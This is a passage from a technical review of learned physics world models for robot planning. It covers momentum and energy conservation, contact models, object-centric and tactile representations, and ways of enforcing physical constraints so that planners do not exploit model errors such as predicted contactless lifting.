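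Opposite pushes don't protect angular momentum by themselves. If one end of a stick receives a push to the left and the other an equal push to the right, the stick starts to spin. Wang, Numerow and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum-Conserving Graph Neural Networks for Deformable Objects*, therefore let their network choose only the strength $w_{ij}$ of a push and fix its direction along the line between the two points:

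$$\Delta p_i = w_{ij}\,\frac{x_i-x_j}{\|x_i-x_j\|}, \qquad \Delta p_j = -\Delta p_i.$$

Two such pushes have no turning effect. For cloth, the network can also bend it where neighbouring triangles meet, using pushes that leave total linear and angular momentum unchanged. Gravity and other outside forces change the total momentum, so the model applies them separately, before the network makes its corrections.

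Wang and colleagues compared this model, MomentumGNN, with MeshGraphNets, a standard network that predicts the acceleration of every point without constraints. They bent a soft armadillo figure out of shape and released it at rest with no outside forces, so its total momentum should have stayed at zero. With MeshGraphNets, the momentum grew rapidly and the figure spun out of the scene. MomentumGNN predicted swinging arms and legs and kept the momentum at zero, although it had been trained only on simple blocks and sheets. It produced 12 frames per second, compared with 14 for MeshGraphNets and 2 for a conventional solver.

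In another scene, a robot hand threw a ball at a basket. The ball went in under the conventional solver and MomentumGNN but veered off course under MeshGraphNets. When Wang and colleagues corrected the MeshGraphNets velocities after each step so that the totals were correct, the ball flew towards the basket but hit the backboard, since individual parts can still be wrong when the totals are right.

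These demonstrations use single scenes and no planner. MomentumGNN also learns from the equations of elasticity rather than from recordings of real objects, so it is a fast substitute for a known simulator.

A model that conserves momentum can still predict that an object moves without being touched. If the model allows forces between the gripper and a carton 20 cm away, it can predict that the carton flies up while the gripper is pushed down equally hard. The arm's motors absorb this recoil, so the plan appears valid. Conservation of momentum also allows two touching objects at rest to fly apart at any speed, since their momenta cancel.

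### Rigid shapes and contact forces

A model can keep an object rigid by predicting one rotation $R$ and one shift $t$ for the whole object instead of a new position for each point. Every point then moves to $x_i' = Rx_i+t$, and since a rotation doesn't change lengths, all distances within the object stay the same. *Few-Shot Neural Differentiable Simulator* (2026) gets the same result in two stages. Its network first predicts each point's new position without enforcing rigidity, and a procedure called shape matching then finds the rigid movement that best fits those predictions and applies it to the object.

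A rigid shape can still move in the wrong way. GPWM keeps objects exactly rigid, yet CEM on raw commands still exploited it.

Shape matching can also hide an error. The screwdriver shaft became too thin when a network averaged two possible turns. Shape matching restores the shaft's full thickness but leaves it unturned, which is wrong whichever way the screwdriver turned. A check for changes of shape would have caught the error before shape matching, but not after.

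Contact needs a different construction, because the true motion changes abruptly there and an ordinary network is continuous. Pfrommer, Halm and Posa (2020), in *ContactNets*, observed that the abrupt motion comes from quantities that vary smoothly, such as the distance between two surfaces. Their network learns this signed distance $\phi$, and a solver works out the motion. If $v$ and $v'$ are the velocities before and after a time step, then

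$$M(v'-v) = F_s + \sum_i J_i^\top\lambda_i,$$

where $F_s$ is the effect of gravity and motors over the step, $\lambda_i$ is the push at contact $i$ and $J_i$ converts it into a push on the whole object. At the end of the step, each distance $\phi_i$ and the part of $\lambda_i$ that presses the surfaces apart must satisfy the three conditions for rigid contact given earlier: no overlap, no pulling and no push across a gap. Finding such pushes is called a complementarity problem, because the distance and the push can't both be positive.

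Suppose a 1 kg ball is 2 cm above a table and, with gravity included, would fall at 1 m/s during a step of 0.04 seconds. It would end up 2 cm inside the table. The solver computes the smallest push that prevents this, 0.5 newton-seconds, which slows the ball to 0.5 m/s and leaves it exactly on the surface. In the next step, the ball comes to rest. If the ball had started 5 cm above the table, the push would have been zero. The solver therefore produces the abrupt change between free fall and contact, and the network only has to learn where the surface is.

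The same conditions rule out the simplest false lift, because the gripper can't push a carton that is 20 cm away.

Training through the solver would be difficult, because moving the learned surface by a tiny amount can turn a predicted miss into a hit and make the error jump. Pfrommer and colleagues instead calculate from each recording the push $F$ that the object must have received, and look for contact forces that would explain it. For a point falling onto flat ground, the training error is

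$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\phi^2\lambda^2+(F-\lambda)^2 \;=\; \frac{\phi^2F^2}{1+\phi^2}.$$

It varies smoothly with $\phi$. Where the recording shows a push, it reaches zero only if the learned surface touches the object at that moment. The full version also has terms for friction and for surfaces the object would have had to pass through.

ContactNets was tested on 570 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden surface, against an ordinary network that had the same knowledge of gravity and inertia but predicted the contact push directly. After training on 32 tosses, ContactNets predicted positions at least as well as the ordinary network did after 256, and it predicted rotations better. In the ordinary network's rollouts, the cube sank into the surface by an average of more than 2 cm, or 20% of its width. The better ContactNets model, which describes the cube by its corners, averaged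 just under 2%.

The solver permits no overlap between the learned surfaces, but these lie slightly away from the real ones, which explains the remaining 2 mm. A planner could exploit this error, for example by steering a ball through a hole that exists only in the learned shape of a cup. It could also exploit a wrong friction coefficient. To hold a 0.5 kg carton between two fingers, each finger must press with 4.1 newtons if the coefficient is 0.6 and 8.2 if it is 0.3. If the model has learned 0.6 but the true coefficient is 0.3, a planner whose objective favours a gentle grip picks 4.1 newtons, and the carton slips out.

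ContactNets also assumes rigid objects, collisions without bounce, and exact knowledge of how the object moves when nothing touches it. Pfrommer and colleagues left planning to future work.

Later work often loosens the contact conditions for speed. Solving their general form exactly is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on large problems. *Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (2025) explains that the simulator MuJoCo therefore solves an easier version, that the simulator Drake uses soft contact patches, and that both approaches soften the motion at contact. The paper aims to simulate hard contacts accurately and still give the planner a useful gradient while objects are apart, where the true gradient is zero.

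*Where to Touch, How to Contact* (2026) replaces the complementarity conditions with a simpler contact model. Its MPC planner can then replan about 100 times a second while the robot moves objects without grasping them.

### How much can a planner still gain?

Suppose a 1 kg puck slides at 1 m/s into an equal puck at rest, and both keep moving along the same line. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be their speeds afterwards. Conservation of momentum requires

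$$v_1+v_2=1.$$

This alone permits a prediction of 1.5 m/s for the second puck, with the first bouncing back at 0.5 m/s. It permits 100 m/s as well. But at 1.5 m/s the pucks would have 1.25 joules of kinetic energy between them, when there were only 0.5 joules before the collision. If energy can't increase,

$$v_1^2+v_2^2\le1,$$

and putting $v_1=1-v_2$ into this gives $0\le v_2\le1$. At the lower end the first puck passes straight through the second. To rule that out, the second puck must move at least as fast as the first, so $v_2\ge0.5$.

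The three rules allow any speed from 0.5 to 1.0 m/s. The true speed depends on how bouncy the pucks are, which the rules don't specify. Suppose it is 0.6 m/s however the first puck approaches, but the network's predictions vary between 0.5 and 1.0 m/s with small changes in the starting position. A planner set to maximise the speed will pick a start for which the prediction is 1.0 m/s. That prediction is 0.4 m/s too high, even though all the network's predictions obey the rules.

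The momentum rule alone put no upper limit on the optimism, so the added rules help a great deal. Which rule helps depends on the task. Here the energy rule sets the upper limit. For a planner that has to leave the second puck undisturbed, the rule that pucks can't pass through each other matters more, because without it the model could predict a speed of zero for that puck.

The possible error grows with each successive collision. If the second puck hits a third and the third hits a fourth, all equal and initially at rest, the fourth actually moves at $0.6^3$, or 0.22 m/s. A model that obeys the rules could still predict 1.0 m/s.

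Data can narrow the range further if the model has the right form. For equal pucks, $v_2=(1+e)/2$, where the bounciness $e$ is 0.2 in this example. A model that learns a single value of $e$ for these pucks may get it wrong, but the error is the same for every starting position, so it doesn't change which candidate the planner picks. If a network can predict a different bounce for each start, its errors can vary between starts, and the planner may pick a start because of its error.

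### Why do Hamiltonian networks predict well?

Greydanus and colleagues presented energy conservation as the main advantage of Hamiltonian networks. Gruver and colleagues dispute that energy conservation explains why these networks predict better. On simulated pendulums with several links or springs, they compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which are ordinary networks that output the rate of change of the state. They then tested the properties of the Hamiltonian network separately.

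Hamiltonian networks made smaller errors than neural ODEs in long rollouts. They conserved their learned energy $\hat H$, as they must, but not the true energy $H$. Among rollouts with the same state error, they violated conservation of $H$ just as much as neural ODEs did, and for both models the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time.

Hamiltonian motion is also symplectic, which implies that a group of nearby states keeps a constant volume in the space of positions and momenta, so the states cannot all converge to one state. Gruver and colleagues trained neural ODEs with a penalty for violating the symplectic condition. Even with the best weight, the penalty hardly improved predictions, and on some systems the networks with the smallest violations predicted worst. This tested only a soft constraint, but the penalty made violations very small in some runs without a consistent benefit.

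What did help was much simpler. In mechanics, positions change only through velocities, and forces change only the velocities:

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=v,\qquad \frac{dv}{dt}=A(q,v).$$

Many Hamiltonian networks have this second-order structure because they separate kinetic from potential energy. When Gruver and colleagues built it into neural ODEs, so that the network learned only the acceleration $A$, most of the gap between neural ODEs and Hamiltonian networks disappeared. A gap remained only on systems described by angles, where the formula for the energy is much shorter than the one for the acceleration and so is easier to learn. On spring pendulums in ordinary coordinates, the two methods did about equally well.

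*Towards Cross Domain Generalization of Hamiltonian Representation via Meta Learning* (2022) cites this result and notes that many researchers still build on symplectic structure. Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) come closest to an experimental reply in *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*. They trained a Hamiltonian network and an ordinary network of almost the same size on the same pendulum data, with the same stepping rule for both and five random seeds.

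After two time units, about a third of a swing, the Hamiltonian network's squared error was 2.2 times smaller than the ordinary network's. After 100 time units, or 16 swings, it was 15.8 times smaller, and the largest energy error was 42 times smaller. The ordinary network's energy error kept growing, while the Hamiltonian network's levelled off after five time units. On a model of two orbiting bodies, the Hamiltonian network's energy error was 8 times smaller.

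A level energy error need not contradict the results of Gruver and colleagues, because the systems differ. The state of a single pendulum is a point in a plane whose axes are angle and momentum. Conserving $\hat H$ confines the state to a closed curve, which lies close to the true one if the slopes are accurate, so the true energy can't vary much. With several links, conserving $\hat H$ still lets the state move over a much larger surface, where the true energy can vary more.

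Neither of Kemunto and colleagues' networks had second-order structure built in. Their result supports the view that the Hamiltonian form helps a network without that structure. They would need a third network to test whether the form adds anything to a network that already has the structure, which is the question Gruver and colleagues' comparison was meant to answer.

Neither study let a planner choose the actions, which is the more important test for exploitation. A law that doesn't reduce the average error may still rule out the few plans that gain energy from nowhere. Second-order structure offers less protection against such plans. It stops the carton from jumping to a new position without a matching velocity, but the network can still give the carton any upward acceleration when nothing is touching it.

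### What does a wrong law cost?

Energy is conserved in a closed system, but a working robot is rarely a closed system because its motors add energy and friction removes it. The camera also captures only part of the scene.

If a model of a puck sliding on a table with friction conserves the energy $p^2/2m+V(q)$, it can reproduce a loss of speed only if $V$ rises in the direction of travel. If the recordings include pucks sliding both ways, $V$ would have to rise both to the right and to the left at the same place. The best compromise is a flat $V$, so the model predicts that the puck never slows down. A planner using this model to move the puck 2 metres in 2 seconds chooses a speed of 1 m/s. With a friction coefficient of 0.1, the real puck stops after 51 cm.

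Adding terms for friction and motors corrects this error, but it may also remove much of the reason for using a Hamiltonian network. On pendulums with drag, Gruver and colleagues found that a neural ODE with second-order structure predicted about as well as a Hamiltonian network with these terms, and that the neural ODE needed far fewer parameters.

They also trained models of several simulated robots in MuJoCo, which push off the ground as they move. They used 40,000 short sequences from agents that had learned to control these robots, and tested the models on 200-step rollouts. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot, because they had trouble fitting even the training data. Building in a law that holds only in part therefore made the predictions less accurate overall. Models with second-order structure predicted best.

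Another problem is that cameras don't record momentum. *Velocity-Inferred Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2025) estimates a pendulum's velocity from successive positions, which works when the positions are accurate. If each position has an independent error of 1 mm and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the velocity error is about 4 cm/s, or about 40% of the speed of a carton rising at 10 cm/s. Calculating momentum from velocity also requires the mass or the inertia matrix, as Piccinini and colleagues point out.

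Energy can also enter from parts the camera can't see. A drawer with a hidden spring starts to close when the gripper lets go. A model that conserves the energy of the visible parts predicts that a drawer at rest on a level rail will stay open, so the planner sends the gripper into a drawer that is closing.

The remedies for learned errors don't work when the law built into the model is wrong. If the law leaves out friction, retraining on more recordings of sliding pucks can't make the model predict that they stop, because no parameter values can represent friction. An uncertainty penalty based on disagreement between networks doesn't help either, because networks with the same wrong equation all predict that the puck keeps sliding. Checking the predicted plan against the same law won't reveal the error, because the prediction already obeys that law.

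## Do models structured by objects and contact plan better?

When no conservation law fits the whole scene, an engineer can build in the weaker fact that the scene consists of separate objects, most of which are stationary at any given moment. An ordinary network without this structure turns one long list of numbers into another, so every motor command slightly changes the predicted position of every object. If some commands make an untouched carton rise slightly in the prediction, the planner tends to select them.

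A structured model keeps a separate state for each object. The model in *Modeling What Changes* applies the same small network to each object $i$ and computes its next position and angle as

$$\hat p_i^{\,t+1} = p_i^{\,t} + g_i\,\Delta_i,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is a predicted movement and the gate $g_i$ is either 0 or 1. When the gate is 0, the model copies the old position exactly.

With the gate at 0, the predicted height of an untouched carton doesn't depend on the commands, so the planner has no false slope to follow. But the network has to learn when to open the gate. If the gate opens when the fingers close just beside a carton, the model predicts the same false lift as before. In the paper's tests on recorded pushes, 3% to 8% of the predicted movements that the gate allowed were for objects that had stayed still.

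### Planning with a motion gate

*Modeling What Changes* compares this gated model with an ordinary dense network in a simulation where a robot pushes 5 cm wide boxes on a table. Both models receive coordinates instead of images. The error measure adds position errors in metres to angle errors in radians, so it is useful mainly for comparing models.

With five boxes on the table, the dense network had an average error of 0.319 and the gated model 0.101. A rule that predicts no movement had an error of 0.107. On the boxes that did move, the gated model was barely better than this rule (0.426 against 0.446, from a single training run). Nearly all its advantage over the dense network therefore came from correctly predicting that still boxes would stay still. Giving the model the true list of moving boxes in place of its own gate didn't reduce its error on them, so the hard part was predicting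 how far and in which direction a pushed box would go. In 20-step rollouts, the dense network's error reached 1.097 and the gated model's 0.293, but the no-movement rule did better than both, at 0.180.

The paper also tested the model's features by adding them one at a time, using three boxes. The error on still boxes was 0.211 for the dense network and 0.111 for a network that handled each box separately. It fell to 0.086 when that network predicted changes in position instead of new positions, and adding the gate reduced it to 0.001. The paper notes that it did not test a dense network that predicts changes, which might have closed part of the gap without separate objects.

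In the planning test, the robot had 60 steps to push one of three boxes to within 5 cm of a goal. A CEM planner scored 256 candidate 15-step plans in each of three rounds and replanned after every step. With the true simulator as its model, the planner solved every episode in about 11 steps, so the search and cost function were good enough for the task, and any failure with a learned model came from the model.

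Both learned models failed in every episode, while random actions succeeded in 15%. The dense network predicted that boxes would move 5 to 10 cm without contact, at least as far as the distance that counts as success. The gated model predicted that no plan would move the box. It had learned from scripted pushes and used the boxes' velocities as a cue for motion, but the planner started from boxes that were almost at rest, so the gate stayed closed. The planner could then rank plans only by the distance between pusher and box, which was also part of its cost. That distance could guide the pusher toward the box but gave no information about which way to push.

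In a second attempt, the gated model received inputs describing contact instead of velocity, and both models were retrained on a mix of scripted and random movements.

| Planner or controller | Success (%) | Average final distance from goal (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| CEM with the true simulator | 100 | 0.1 |
| Hand-written controller | 95 | 4.5 |
| CEM with the gated model | 23 ± 6 | 20.4 |
| Random actions | 15 | 28.1 |
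| CEM with the dense network | 0 | 31.8 |

The gated model's three training runs succeeded in 5, 3 and 6 episodes out of 20 each. According to the paper, this is not significantly better than random actions, and the weakest run only matched them. The gated model's advantage over the dense network is more reliable, because the dense network failed in all 60 episodes and on average left the box farther from the goal than random pushing did. Broader data alone did not stop the dense network from predicting motion without contact.

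Both models were tested with the same planner on the same task, but the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect because the gated model also handled each box separately, predicted changes instead of positions, and had hand-designed contact inputs. The new inputs and the new data were introduced together, so either could explain the improvement from 0% to 23%. The paper reports what happened when the robot executed the plans, but not what the models had predicted would happen.

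### Finding objects in images

A robot with a camera doesn't receive a list of objects. Many models therefore divide the image into slots, each a short list of numbers that should describe one object. An encoder compares every slot $n$ with the features of every image region $l$ and computes the share of the region that belongs to the slot:

$$A_{n,l} = \frac{\exp(q_n\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}{\sum_m \exp(q_m\cdot k_l/\sqrt d)}.$$

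Here $q_n$ comes from the slot, $k_l$ from the region, and $d$ is the length of a slot. The shares for each region add up to 1, so a region that goes to the carton's slot is no longer available to the gripper's. The encoder then updates each slot from its regions and repeats the process. Slots have no fixed order, so the planner has to pair the predicted slots with those of the goal image before computing the cost. It usually chooses the pairing with the smallest total distance.

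*Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec et al., 2026) contains the cleanest comparison of slots with an unstructured representation. All its models start from the same frozen image features and plan on PushT using CEM with replanning. DINO-WM represents an image with 196 patches, while the slot models use about 1% as many numbers.

| Model | Success on PushT (%) |
|---|---|
| DINO-WM with image patches | 91.3 |
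| DINO-WM's predictor with object slots | 60.7 |
| Slots, with future steps predicted jointly | 76.0 |
| The same, with objects hidden during training | 88.7 |

The first two rows differ only in representation, and dividing the scene into objects lowered performance by 31 percentage points. Nam and colleagues explain that a slot model can fall back on predicting each object from its own past. This works for most frames, since a block's motion usually doesn't change from one frame to the next, but planning requires predicting how the block responds to the pusher.

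The remedy, used in the last row, hides one object's history during training, except for its first frame. The model must then infer where that object went from the movements of everything else. This brought the success rate almost back to DINO-WM's. If each rate comes from 150 trials (50 problems with three random seeds), the remaining difference is four trials.

The main practical gain was speed, as planning for 50 problems took 673 seconds instead of 5,763. The comparison covers one task with one movable block, where separating objects offers little benefit, and it reports only whether the executed plans succeeded.

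In *Slot-MPC*, Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026) report that planning with slots beat planning without them on simulated manipulation tasks, and that gradient planning did better than sampling when the recordings covered few states and actions. Their planner can start from actions proposed by a policy trained on expert demonstrations, which keeps the search near recorded behaviour. The advantage of gradient planning may therefore not hold when the search starts from random actions.

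*Unifying Object-Centric World Models and Diffusion Policy* (2026) tests the parts of a system in which a world model chooses subgoals and a policy trained on demonstrations carries them out. Removing either the object-based encoder or a separate network that predicts contact made the system succeed less often.

### Touch as a signal of contact

Dividing an image into objects doesn't reveal whether two of them are touching. From across the table, a hand resting on a cloth looks much like one hovering just above it, so a model that receives only camera images may average the two outcomes, as with the carton that rose half a centimetre per step. Sensors in the fingertips can distinguish the two cases before the prediction starts.

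*Visuo-Tactile World Models* tests this with a robot hand that has a sensor in each of its four fingertips. Each sensor films a soft pad from the inside as objects press into it. The paper compares a model trained on camera images alone with one trained on camera and fingertip images. Both use the same 124 recordings of eight tasks, including failed attempts.

False motion is measured in videos that both models generate from the action sequences of real recordings. A tracking program follows points on objects that nothing touches, in the real video and in the generated one, and the two paths are compared by their Fréchet distance. This is the length of the shortest leash that could connect two people walking the paths, one on each, at any speed but never backwards. Since the real object stays still, a large distance means that the generated object moved without cause.

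Touch reduced the distance of this false motion by about 29% on average over five tasks. The reduction was 66% for wiping with a cloth, 44% for placing fruit and 16% for pushing fruit. Neither the change for stacking cubes nor the increase for scribbling with a marker was statistically significant. For objects that really moved, touch brought the predicted paths about 33% closer to the true ones.

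Both models had the same recordings and received the same actions, so touch probably explains the difference. But the actions came from human operators, so the 29% figure doesn't measure how much false motion a planner would find.

The paper tests planning separately, on the real robot. CEM planned two seconds of motion using ten rounds of 36 candidates each, and the robot executed the best plan without observing the scene while moving. CEM scored candidates only by comparing their predicted camera features with those of a goal image, so touch could help only by improving the predictions. Both models always reached a button, a task that requires little knowledge of contact. The model with touch did 10% better on pushing fruit, 11% better on stacking cubes, 31% better on wiping, and 35% better on a task that required reaching an object and then pushing it.

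These averages come from five trials per task. If each trial were scored only as a success or failure, every task's success rate would be a multiple of 20%, so the scores probably include partial credit for subgoals. With so few trials, one or two lucky attempts could account for the smaller gains. All trials also used the scene and objects from the training recordings.

In the reach-and-push task, the camera-only plans consistently left the hand slightly above the object, so the push moved nothing. The plans from the model with touch brought the hand down onto the object first. The camera-only failure is what one would expect if that model predicted that the object would move without contact.

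Fingertip sensors only measure the present, however. The model has to predict both the touch signal and the image for every later step, and the planner can exploit errors in either. These predictions are likely to be weakest for rare events. *FeelWorld* (2026), a later model, also predicts whether an object is slipping. Slips made up only 0.93% of the examples in its data, so its training gives extra weight to cases the model predicts poorly.

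### Three-dimensional shape

Contact also depends on the objects' shapes, which a single slot describes only roughly. *Learning Action-Conditional and Object-Centric Gaussian Splatting World Models for Rigid Objects* (Kreber, Mack and Stueckler, 2026) represents each object as a cloud of small, flat, blurred discs fitted to images from many angles. Its network takes the recent clouds of the objects and the robot's tool, and the tool's planned path. At each step it predicts one rotation and one shift for each object, so objects keep their shape.

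In prediction tests, the detailed shape helped. The average error for moving objects was 0.72 cm in position and 12.5 degrees in rotation, and it rose to 0.83 cm and 14.1 degrees when the network had to compress each object into a single list of numbers at the start. Variety in the training data mattered almost as much, since training on 16 household objects instead of 65 raised the position error to 0.82 cm.

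A version of CEM used the model to plan pushes on a simulated table holding one to five objects. The robot moved a chosen object to within 1 cm of its target in 79% of episodes. In a second task, it cleared all objects from the middle of the table in 74% of episodes. The only baseline was a simple rule for the second task, which drove the tool into whichever object was farthest from where it should be. It succeeded in 14%.

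That contrast shows that looking ahead works better than a crude rule, but it doesn't show whether 3D shape helps. Kreber and colleagues found no other learned model they could test in the same setting. They could have run the planner with the compressed version of their own model, but they compared the two versions only on prediction. Some of the failures they describe had little to do with prediction. The robot kept switching between objects, or got stuck in the middle of a cluster, because the cost function did not clearly favor dealing with one object first.

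A model that keeps objects rigid can still predict that they overlap. In a recording of a real robot pushing household objects, the model missed a contact between the tool and a box. Kreber and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors may have made the two overlap in the prediction, a situation the model had never seen in training.

### Predicted and executed success on a crowded shelf

*SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) compares the predicted outcomes of the chosen plans with the executed outcomes, which none of the planning tests above does. Its robot has to expose or move objects that are behind others on a shelf. The system reconstructs the shelf from a few camera views with depth and describes each object by its centre, its size and the probability that it exists, with extra slots for objects that may be hidden.

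Each action specifies an object and a move of up to 8 cm left, right, back or forward. For every object, the learned model predicts a displacement and, like the gate described earlier, whether the object moves at all. It also predicts whether the action is physically possible. A language model suggests which objects to consider, and a tree search looks two moves ahead. In the main test, the robot gets no new images during an episode of up to 12 moves, so it relies on the learned model to track the objects on the shelf.

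In simulation, the system succeeded in 80.8% of episodes. When Raj and Xiao replaced their model with ParticleFormer, a world model that represents the scene as a 3D point cloud, success fell to 72.8%. They kept the reconstruction, candidate actions, scoring and amount of search the same. ParticleFormer also represents 3D geometry, so this well-controlled swap compares modeling whole objects with modeling points and doesn't test whether having structure helps. Raj and Xiao also trained their own model to cope with reconstruction errors, and they don't list training among the things they held fixed.

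The size of the advantage is uncertain too. The 80.8% success rate has a standard error of 3.5 points. If ParticleFormer's is similar, the 8-point difference is about 1.6 times its standard error. Taking new images after every move raised the success rates to 86.3% and 82.3%, which halved the difference.

Over 500 episodes, predicted and actual success agreed in 89.2%. In 7.0%, the model predicted success but the robot failed, and in the remaining 3.8%, the model predicted failure but the robot succeeded. Raj and Xiao also report that 91.7% of the predicted successes were real. These figures imply that the model predicted success in about 84% of episodes and the robot achieved it in about 81%. This overestimate of 3 points is far smaller than the losses of GPWM's noise searches on picking and pushing, although success and progress are different measures.

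The set-up may explain this better than the object-based model. An action such as "shift the box to the left" already assumes that the robot reaches the box and keeps hold of it or pushes it squarely. The model never has to predict whether the fingers touch the box, so the planner can't exploit a near miss that the model mistakes for contact. The search is also short, with 32 iterations per decision. Raj and Xiao don't give the same figures for ParticleFormer, so we can't tell whether its plans were more overrated in the same set-up.

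Mistakes in reconstructing the current scene, such as missing an object in the back row, caused more failures than wrong predictions of what a move would do (7.6% of episodes versus 5.2%). With the true starting geometry, the success rate rose from 80.8% to 87.8%.

On a real Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, the system succeeded in 12 of 20 trials. Three of the eight failures came from faulty reconstruction and two from wrong predictions. In the other three, the gripper slipped or moved the object too little, which the model couldn't predict because its action definitions assume contact.

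## How can physical rules be enforced during planning?

An engineer can leave the learned model as it is and apply physical rules to its predictions while the robot plans. This works with any model whose predictions show where the objects are, and adding a rule requires no retraining. *P3* (2026), which plans with a diffusion model (a generative model that turns noise into a trajectory in many small steps), writes such rules in a general form. Each rule $j$ has a residual $c_j(\hat\tau) \ge 0$, which is zero if the predicted trajectory $\hat\tau$ obeys the rule and otherwise gives the size of the violation. The plan's total violation is

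$$c(\hat\tau) = A\big(c_1(\hat\tau),\dots,c_J(\hat\tau)\big),$$

where $A$ can be the maximum or the sum. With noisy measurements the maximum is easier to interpret, because many tiny residuals can add up to the same sum as one floating carton.

### A test for contactless motion

Suppose the carton starts at rest on the table and only the gripper can move it. Let $\hat h_t$ be the carton's predicted height above its starting position and $\hat d_t$ the predicted gap between the carton and the nearest part of the gripper. The carton can't rise before the gripper first touches it, so the violation is the greatest height it reaches before then:

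$$c = \max\{\hat h_t : \hat d_k > \varepsilon \text{ for all } k \le t\}.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ allows for small errors in the predicted positions. Here it is 5 mm.

Suppose a plan predicts that the carton rises 0.5 cm per step for 30 steps while the gripper stays at least 3 cm away, as in the picking plans Ren and colleagues obtained from PointWorld. The gap exceeds 5 mm at every step, so every height counts toward the violation, and the largest is 15 cm. If the engineer allows 1 cm for height errors, the violation is 15 times the limit and the planner rejects the plan.

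The test stops applying once the gripper touches the carton, so it would miss a plan in which the gripper taps the carton and the carton then floats upwards. To catch this, a program can use Newton's second law to compute the upward force $F_t$ that the predicted motion requires at each step. A 0.5 kg carton that rises at a steady 5 cm/s needs 4.9 newtons at every step. Once the carton has left the table, only the gripper can supply that force, so the program rejects any step that requires it while the gap between gripper and carton is above $\varepsilon$.

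### Penalties and hard constraints

The simplest way to use the violation is to add it to the cost:

$$\min_a\; \hat C(a) + \beta\,c(\hat\tau).$$

The cost is again the number of centimetres by which the carton ends up below 15 cm. The false lift has a predicted cost of 0 and a violation of 15. A real grasp that lifts the carton to 11 cm has a cost of 4 and no violation. The planner prefers the real grasp only if the false lift's penalty, $15\beta$, is greater than 4, so the weight $\beta$ must exceed about 0.27.

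If the search finds no grasp, the planner must choose between the false lift and leaving the carton on the table, which costs 15. It chooses the false lift whenever $\beta$ is below 1. A very large weight can make the planner reject sound plans. With $\beta = 100$, a 2 mm measurement error adds 20 to the cost of a sound plan, so the planner leaves the carton where it is.

Squaring the violation makes the penalty smoother but never fully removes the error. Suppose that, in the model, the planner can float the carton to any height $h$. The planner then minimises $15 - h + \beta h^2$, which is smallest at $h = 1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, the carton still floats half a centimetre above the table.

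A hard constraint requires $c = 0$ instead of putting a fixed price on violations. The augmented Lagrangian method approaches this by raising the price until the violation disappears. It alternates between two steps:

$$a \leftarrow \arg\min_a\; \hat C(a) + \lambda c + \tfrac{\rho}{2}c^2, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \rho\,c.$$

In the floating example with $\rho = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$, the planner first lifts the carton by 1 cm. The update then raises $\lambda$ to 1, so the penalty from $\lambda$ cancels the gain from each centimetre of lift, and the carton stays on the table.

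That plan satisfies the constraint but is useless, because the constraint has no gradient that would lead the gripper to the carton. An engineer can supply one by letting the optimiser also choose the lifting force $F_t$ and requiring $F_t\,\hat d_t = 0$. With a force of 4.9 newtons and a distance of 3 cm, the product is 0.147 newton-metres, which the optimiser can reduce by giving up the lift or moving the gripper closer.

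Ziakas, Bar and Russo (2026), in *Grounding Generated Videos in Feasible Plans via World Models*, use an augmented Lagrangian to correct plans that come from a video model. The video model receives the first and last frames and generates the frames between them. In some of these videos the block changes shape or the agent appears in two places at once. The planner encodes the frames as features $z_t$ and then adjusts features and actions together, subject to

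$$z_{t+1} = \hat f(z_t, a_t) \quad\text{for every } t,$$

where $\hat f$ is DINO-WM. (The full version also gives the model some earlier states.) Ziakas and colleagues compared this planner with UniPi, a method that infers commands directly from the same videos. The table shows the percentage of 50 problems solved.

| Source of the video | PushT, direct | PushT, constrained | Wall, direct | Wall, constrained |
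|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video model without task training | 0 | 56 | 14 | 76 |
| Video model trained on 100 demonstrations | 10 | 80 | 18 | 90 |
| Recording of an expert | 52 | 98 | 100 | 100 |

The PushT goals lay 25 steps ahead and the Wall goals 50. CEM with DINO-WM and no video solved 74% on both.

The constraint made the videos more useful, but it also helps if the planner can ignore a bad video. On PushT, the constrained planner solved 68% of problems without any video, so the videos from the untrained model made it worse. When Ziakas and colleagues forced the planner to follow the features of the better videos exactly and let it choose only the actions, it solved 12% of problems, compared with 82% for the full method in the same test.

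This constraint also comes from a learned model. If DINO-WM predicts that an agent will pass through a wall, a plan that sends it through the wall satisfies the constraint. Enforcing a physical rule would require another constraint that doesn't depend on DINO-WM's dynamics.

A safety rate alone is a poor measure of such methods, because a robot can obey most rules by standing still. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026), which adds constraints and safety margins to MPC in a learned feature space, therefore also reports how often the robot both reaches the goal and obeys the constraints in the same run.

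### Projection

A program can also correct a prediction instead of penalising it. After each model step, it replaces the predicted state $\hat s$ with the nearest state in the permitted set $\mathcal P$:

$$\tilde s = \arg\min_{x\in\mathcal P}\|x-\hat s\|^2.$$

The model then makes its next prediction from $\tilde s$. For the carton, $\mathcal P$ could contain the states in which the carton is on the table or touches the gripper. After one step of the false lift, the carton is 0.5 cm above the table and 3 cm from the gripper. The nearest permitted state has the carton back on the table, so the false lift is undone before the next prediction.

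The result changes if the program projects only the final state. In that state the carton is 15 cm up, and closing the 3 cm gap between the gripper and the carton is a much smaller correction than lowering the carton by 15 cm. The projected state therefore shows the gripper touching a lifted carton, which obeys the rule. But the projection doesn't change the robot's commands, which still close the fingers on air.

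To avoid this, the program can project onto whole trajectories that some sequence of commands would produce. *Dynamics-aware Diffusion Models for Planning and Control* (2025) does this with

$$\tau' = \mathcal F\mathcal F^{\dagger}\hat\tau,$$

where the matrix $\mathcal F$ generates the trajectories that obey the system's dynamics. Its pseudo-inverse $\mathcal F^\dagger$ finds the inputs that come closest to reproducing $\hat\tau$, and $\mathcal F$ turns them back into a trajectory. The method applies a scaled version of this projection at each denoising step, so the plan approaches the dynamics gradually. A single matrix can't describe a carton that moves only when something touches it, however.

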